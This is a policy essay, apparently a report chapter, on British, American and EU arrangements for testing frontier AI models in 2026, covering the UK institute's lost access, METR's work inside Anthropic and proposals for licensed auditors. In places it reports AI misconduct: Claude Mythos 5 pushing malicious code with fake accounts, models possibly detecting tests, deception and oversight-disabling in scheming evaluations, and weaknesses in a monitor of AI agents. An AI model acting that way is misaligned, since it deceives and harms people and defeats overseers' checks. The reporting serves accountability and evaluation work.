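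*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons a senior US official gave Politico for reviewing new models first. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also suggested that the government was entitled to go first "because they're American companies," and said it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from a few testers in an allied government that already shares secret intelligence with the United States.

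Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had changed its mind. On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would again test models before release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that evaluations of "the latest generation" of models were already under way, after work with the developers and the US government. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan was "very confident" of continued access, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

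Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the Telegraph's report. Later access could not fully make up for the delay, because tests of a model already on the market can still find flaws for the developer to fix but come too late to affect the decision to release it.

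### What the institute could do about it

The institute had no power to demand access to the models, fine the companies or delay a launch in Britain. It could test a public model as an ordinary customer, but only with the normal safeguards in place. It could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British organizations. The institute could also tell the public that it had not tested a model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, but a body that relies on a company's goodwill has to be careful about criticizing that company.

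Ministers seem to have secured the reversal mainly through diplomacy. According to the Telegraph, Narayan lobbied for it, and he gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. The Cabinet Office mentioned work with the developers, so they may have helped in private, but neither company publicly asked for the tests to resume when reporters gave it the chance.

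The US government looks like the main cause of the break. OpenAI had shared Astra only weeks earlier, and Anthropic had submitted all its previous models, so neither company had shown any sign of wanting to leave. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the White House's request became public, and it is unclear when officials first made that request. The claim that every new model had gone through US review first is also hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of Astra, unless US agencies had finished reviewing that model before the testing began.

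The White House asked the companies to wait, and they could in principle have refused. But in the earlier illustration, losing an institute's testing would cost a developer only $5 million a year. Suppose it thought that refusing the White House carried a 1 percent chance of new export controls, and that these would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss would be

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

or twice what it would lose by going without the institute's tests for a whole year. Anthropic had been through export controls three months earlier and probably put the chance well above 1 percent.

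So the developers left because a more powerful government wanted them to, and they did not need the service enough to resist. They did not leave because they disliked the institute's findings, although that is the most obvious danger for a voluntary service. As with the US center, the threat had little to do with the budget that the proposal expects companies to defend.

### Unwelcome findings and the July test

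The institute's staff did not become noticeably timid after losing access. In October, the month access resumed, they published an investigation of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could detect that they were in a test.

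The episode also embarrassed the institute, whose staff had run the test with a live internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. They reported that no harm resulted. But a public tester depends heavily on its reputation for competence, and another accident like this would give a developer a defensible reason to withhold its next model from the institute.

### Survival under a new prime minister

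Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the institute belonged. On July 21, *'Phenomenal waste of time'* (Koopman, 2026) described criticism of the decision. A week later, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) said that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across the government. Ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

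The institute was small and had no founding law, so it could easily have disappeared in the reorganization. It kept working, apparently under the Cabinet Office, which answered questions about it in September and announced its new evaluations in October. At the end of November, its website still named the abolished department. The institute has now lasted through two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party.

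By then the institute was closer to the center of power than before. On November 29 its directors sent Burnham a briefing on the growing risks of AI, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

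Burnham had the institute publish the letter the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he wanted from the institute. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Governments would commit to keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and incidents, and letting independent experts check how developers manage those risks. The institute was to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

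Burnham also offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. His government's Budget had added £500 million for a group of programs that included testing advanced AI. The money must also cover cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and local councils, so the total is a poor guide to the institute's future income.

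### Industry or government as the client

In Britain, the prime minister was urging the companies to use the institute's service, the reverse of what the proposal expects. The institute was useful to him because it could tell him what the companies' models could do, and because its expertise gave Britain a role in international talks even though firms elsewhere build most of the leading models. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, so the institute's reputation also helps British foreign policy.

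The institute describes its purpose as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding" of AI's risks. In June its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Developers supply models and receive useful findings in return, but the institute's main client appears to be government. Government demand explains the institute's survival much better than industry's dependence on its work does.

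In this respect the institute is more like the Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its main clients in an election, than like NIST. Its own client, the prime minister, is more powerful but can also lose office. So far each new prime minister has wanted to keep the institute, partly because AI has kept moving up the political agenda. Burnham gave his warning days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled.

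The proposal is meant for years when political attention fades, which Britain has not yet had. The institute's survival therefore can't show whether industry would rescue it in such a year. The dispute in September is weak evidence that it would not.

Working so closely with the prime minister has risks. Burnham had good reason to publish a letter that supported his call for an international agreement, but he would have less reason to publish a finding that a model used in British public services was unsafe, or that a company he hoped would invest in Britain had been careless. A government body that relies on the prime minister's interest would find it hard to release such a finding without his support.

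### Whether to make testing compulsory

Labour once planned to give the institute's work a legal basis. In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The government never brought the bill to Parliament.

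The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator on July 13, 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator would be able to compel developers to provide models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identified harm. The group praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but argued that nothing connected the AI Security Institute's findings to regulatory action.

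The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view after the access dispute. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute early access to models or information about incidents, or guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a right to examine models and the lack of a power to halt a release.

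The last of these matters even when access is good. If the institute had tested Mythos 5.1 in August and found it dangerous, Anthropic could still have released the model. In October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he could only urge them to comply.

In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports his argument for expert institutions. But the first inspectors, though too few, could enter mills and enforce the law, whereas the AI Security Institute has no right of entry despite having more than 100 technical experts.

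On December 5 Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent testing to become an established requirement of advanced AI development, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She wanted the requirement to cover even models that anyone can download. OpenAI also supports legislation, at least in the United States, but its June plan for the US center would not let testers block a release.

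Ministers have two main arguments for keeping testing voluntary. Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligent AI, and copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. The argument also has little to do with the institute's difficulty, which is getting access to models that companies build abroad.

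Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a stronger case on the BBC on December 6. He argued that American and Chinese companies develop the most advanced models and might keep their newest products out of Britain if it alone passed a restrictive law. British hospitals and businesses would then lose tools they need, including tools for defending against AI-enabled attacks. The government would rather seek common international rules through the G20, though Burnham has kept open the option of acting sooner.

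Reynolds is right that Britain has limited bargaining power, but keeping testing voluntary does not secure access either. Britain had no testing law in September and still went without Mythos 5.1. The government's nearer-term plans are also much narrower than the committee wants. Ministers are considering changes to a cybersecurity bill that would help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, so the government would learn more about failures after they happen.

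A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would have changed only part of the September dispute. It could have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there. The developers would then have faced both a British legal duty and a White House request. The easiest way to satisfy both would have been to delay the British launch until American agencies had finished their reviews and the institute had then tested the models. If American reviews stayed within the 30 days set out in President Trump's June order, British customers might have waited a month or two for the new models.

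## Private evaluators, licensed auditors and tests required by law

A law could require testing without assigning it to a public institute. Private evaluators already run many of the same tests, and some American legislators want to license such organizations as auditors. As these substitutes improve, a developer loses less if a public institute closes.

The nearest substitute is the developer's own staff. They can examine a model throughout its training, long before outsiders see it, and they know which internal data to look at. But the developer pays them and decides what to publish. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version, where its best estimate was only slightly below two and it acknowledged that the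 true figure might be higher. The public learned of the difference because METR, an outside evaluator, had read the private version. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

### What private evaluators do, and on what terms

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that relies on donations. Its best-known test measures the length of tasks an AI model can finish without help. Staff record how long human experts take to complete software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also examines developers' defenses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and another group, Redwood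 Research, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Apollo Research, a London evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who control it. Its testers might give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers plan to replace it, and watch whether it tries to disable their oversight or lies about what it did. In 2025 Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which had been unusually ready to deceive people. Apollo had no power to make Anthropic respond, but Anthropic published the advice, trained the model further and released a later version that it judged much improved.

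METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models and free usage. Because this costs a large developer very little, METR is a strong substitute for a public tester.

The terms of access vary. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through, for any reason, and could redact non-public information. METR sent them the draft as a notice and did not ask for their approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review that METR published in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the company redacted nothing.

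A closer arrangement began that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It was also using the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms reported in Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly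 whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be one. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research building with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The objection about authority is the strongest, because better disclosure or a bigger staff would not answer it. How much the social ties matter is easier to judge from what METR has been willing to publish.

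### METR's report on AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. If each model helps build the next one sooner, outsiders have less time to test each model before a stronger one replaces it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

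The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including those the company never released, had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

METR's 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

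Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labor, human or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles, and nearly half of the growth comes from the extra computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to give them more computing power, and that counting the added computing power separately brings AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but that is different from the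 computing power used for experiments.

The dispute affects policy, because Tadepalli's answer favors limits on computing power for research. Outsiders can't easily settle it, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could disclose that its conclusions relied on redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence, but readers had to trust its judgment about what that evidence showed.

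Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted parts. She said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026).

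The reason has some merit. If the concern is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing methods that would speed up Anthropic's rivals could make the problem worse. But this is a much weaker argument against letting a few officials read the report in confidence. The UK's AI Security Institute has staff who are used to handling secrets, and they could check METR's reasoning without revealing the evidence. A public institute would be well suited to this job because no private evaluator could do it with the same public authority, but it would need either Anthropic's consent or a law granting it access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

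Anthropic influenced the work in other ways. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. It also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined. METR disclosed both facts and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

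None of this seems to have made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for counting one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This headline finding was easier to publish because Anthropic broadly agreed with it, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already calling for the industry to slow down for much the same reason. A finding that Anthropic should postpone a profitable model would be a harder test of the arrangement.

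### Plans to license or appoint evaluators

Several plans would make private evaluation more formal. The most developed is in the draft Great American AI Act, which covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, each developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an "independent verification organization," a private auditor licensed by the US center. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It would then report to the center, which could revoke the auditor's license for serious failures of independence or for using obsolete methods.

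The developer would choose its auditor, so an auditor known to be strict could lose clients to a more lenient one. The center's power to revoke licenses is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the center has enough staff to notice lenient audits and the political freedom to penalize the auditors responsible. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. Without this protection, few firms might take the work because the losses could be so large, but the protection also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

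Under the draft, an unfavorable audit would not block a release. Transformer points out that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. But an auditor could refer violations to the attorney general, and breaking the draft's transparency rules could bring a court order or a fine of up to $1 million a day. A full year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which is 73 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but less than 1 percent for a company with $50 billion.

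Licensing auditors would change the center's position more than another testing agreement would. Developers would need licensed auditors to comply with the law, and only the center could license those auditors. Developers would then need the center somewhat as drug companies need the FDA. But they would need it for its licenses, and might not care whether it kept any staff who could test a model.

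States have had similar ideas. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this requirement as the bill's main difference from laws in California and New York. Under such requirements, the company normally hires and pays the auditor. The group Fathom developed the idea of independent verification organizations. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom representative cites bills, studies and pilot projects from California to Connecticut. The federal draft uses the same idea but could displace some of the state versions. It would restrict state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

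The Federation of American Scientists would take the choice of evaluator away from developers by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers to check the government's classified assessments of AI models. These centers are private or university-run organizations that work almost entirely for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE list of software flaws. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money, but they might hesitate to contradict the Defense Department, which funds them. Federal agencies would make the final decision on which models need early government review. That review is voluntary, so a bad finding could not stop a release.

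At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. A bad finding could then lead the government to stop work on a model before it was ready to release. Amodei had earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the regulator, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Legislators who adopted his plan would have to decide who appoints and pays the evaluators, and the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on that decision.

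The table compares these arrangements with the FAA's system for delegating aircraft certification (ODA). It assumes that the developer pays for audits under the draft Act, since companies usually pay for their own audits.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens and office space | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic agrees |
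| Draft Great American AI Act | Developer, from licensed auditors | Developer | Probably the developer; the center can revoke the license | Only through a court |
| Research-center plan | Defense Department | Federal government | Defense Department | No |
| Aircraft delegation | Manufacturer, with FAA approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer or FAA | Yes, unless the FAA overrules it |

### How auditing AI differs from aircraft delegation

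In some ways the AI evaluators look better placed than Boeing's unit members. They usually work for a separate organization, so a developer's managers cannot cut their pay or refuse them a promotion. METR can also publish its disagreements, whereas Boeing's engineers were supposed to settle theirs inside the company first. But an evaluator can still lose its access, and a licensed auditor with three or four large clients could hardly afford to lose one. The commercial pressure would be on the firm, which might pass it on to its staff.

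Members of Boeing's unit had legal authority, which METR lacks. If a member refused to sign a finding, the refusal was an obstacle at least until someone overruled it. But a developer can release its model immediately after receiving a critical report from METR.

Aviation also had detailed rules to check against, such as the fire rule for seat fabric. AI has few such rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. She writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do so. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but whether the plan is good enough is still mostly a matter of expert opinion.

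Agreed rules did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, but because the FAA had put its guidance in writing, investigators could trace Boeing's four-second assumption to that guidance and challenge the assumption. When an AI evaluator relies on its own judgment and redacted evidence, a later investigator may have much less to examine.

Aviation regulators could judge delegation by decades of figures on deaths. AI has incident reports but no comparable record, and the disasters that evaluators worry about most have not happened. A lenient auditor could work for years without anyone being able to tell it from a careful one. Licensing auditors would therefore be hard, because the US center would have to judge them by their methods, with little evidence about which methods work.

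AI evaluators learn about a model largely from what its developer shows them, a weakness they share with aviation regulators. Boeing's descriptions of MCAS helped persuade the FAA that the system was routine. METR's long stay at Anthropic is a serious attempt to address this weakness, since people who attend meetings and talk to researchers can find out what to ask for. The stay did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the check on computing power.

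### Demand created by law in the European Union

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from hackers and thieves, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

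The requirement that outsiders do the testing comes from a code of practice, not the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

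Under the code, a developer must test a model with systemic risk internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as adding uncertainty about the risk.

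The second exception makes sense while so few groups can do the work, but it weakens the demand for evaluators that the rule creates. A company that can't find an evaluator may still release its model, so it has no strong legal reason to keep evaluators in business. When evaluators are available, the company picks one and normally pays for it. A public institute could benefit from this market, but the code doesn't guarantee it a role.

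The AI Office has powers that neither the British nor the American body has. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Through the AI Office, the Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

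Developers still do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, unlike drug makers, which need the FDA's. The office has to find problems and act on them, usually after the model is on sale, and it needs technical experts to do so. Some of that help comes from METR, which is also a partner of the UK institute and belongs to a consortium run by the US center. The same small pool of specialists therefore helps developers, public institutes and a regulator, and if a few of them left for better-paid jobs, it could weaken all three.

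European technical standards are supposed to make these duties more precise. A company that follows a "harmonized" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, in some cases until August 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

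That request did not cover general-purpose models, for which the code of practice takes the place of standards. The code is much less exact than an aircraft rule, and leaves developers and the AI Office to argue over what counts as a "qualified" evaluator or an acceptable risk. Companies also send many of the experts who write European standards. These experts have the technical knowledge to write standards that companies can follow, but their involvement lets the industry influence the rules it will have to meet without challenging the AI Office or its budget.
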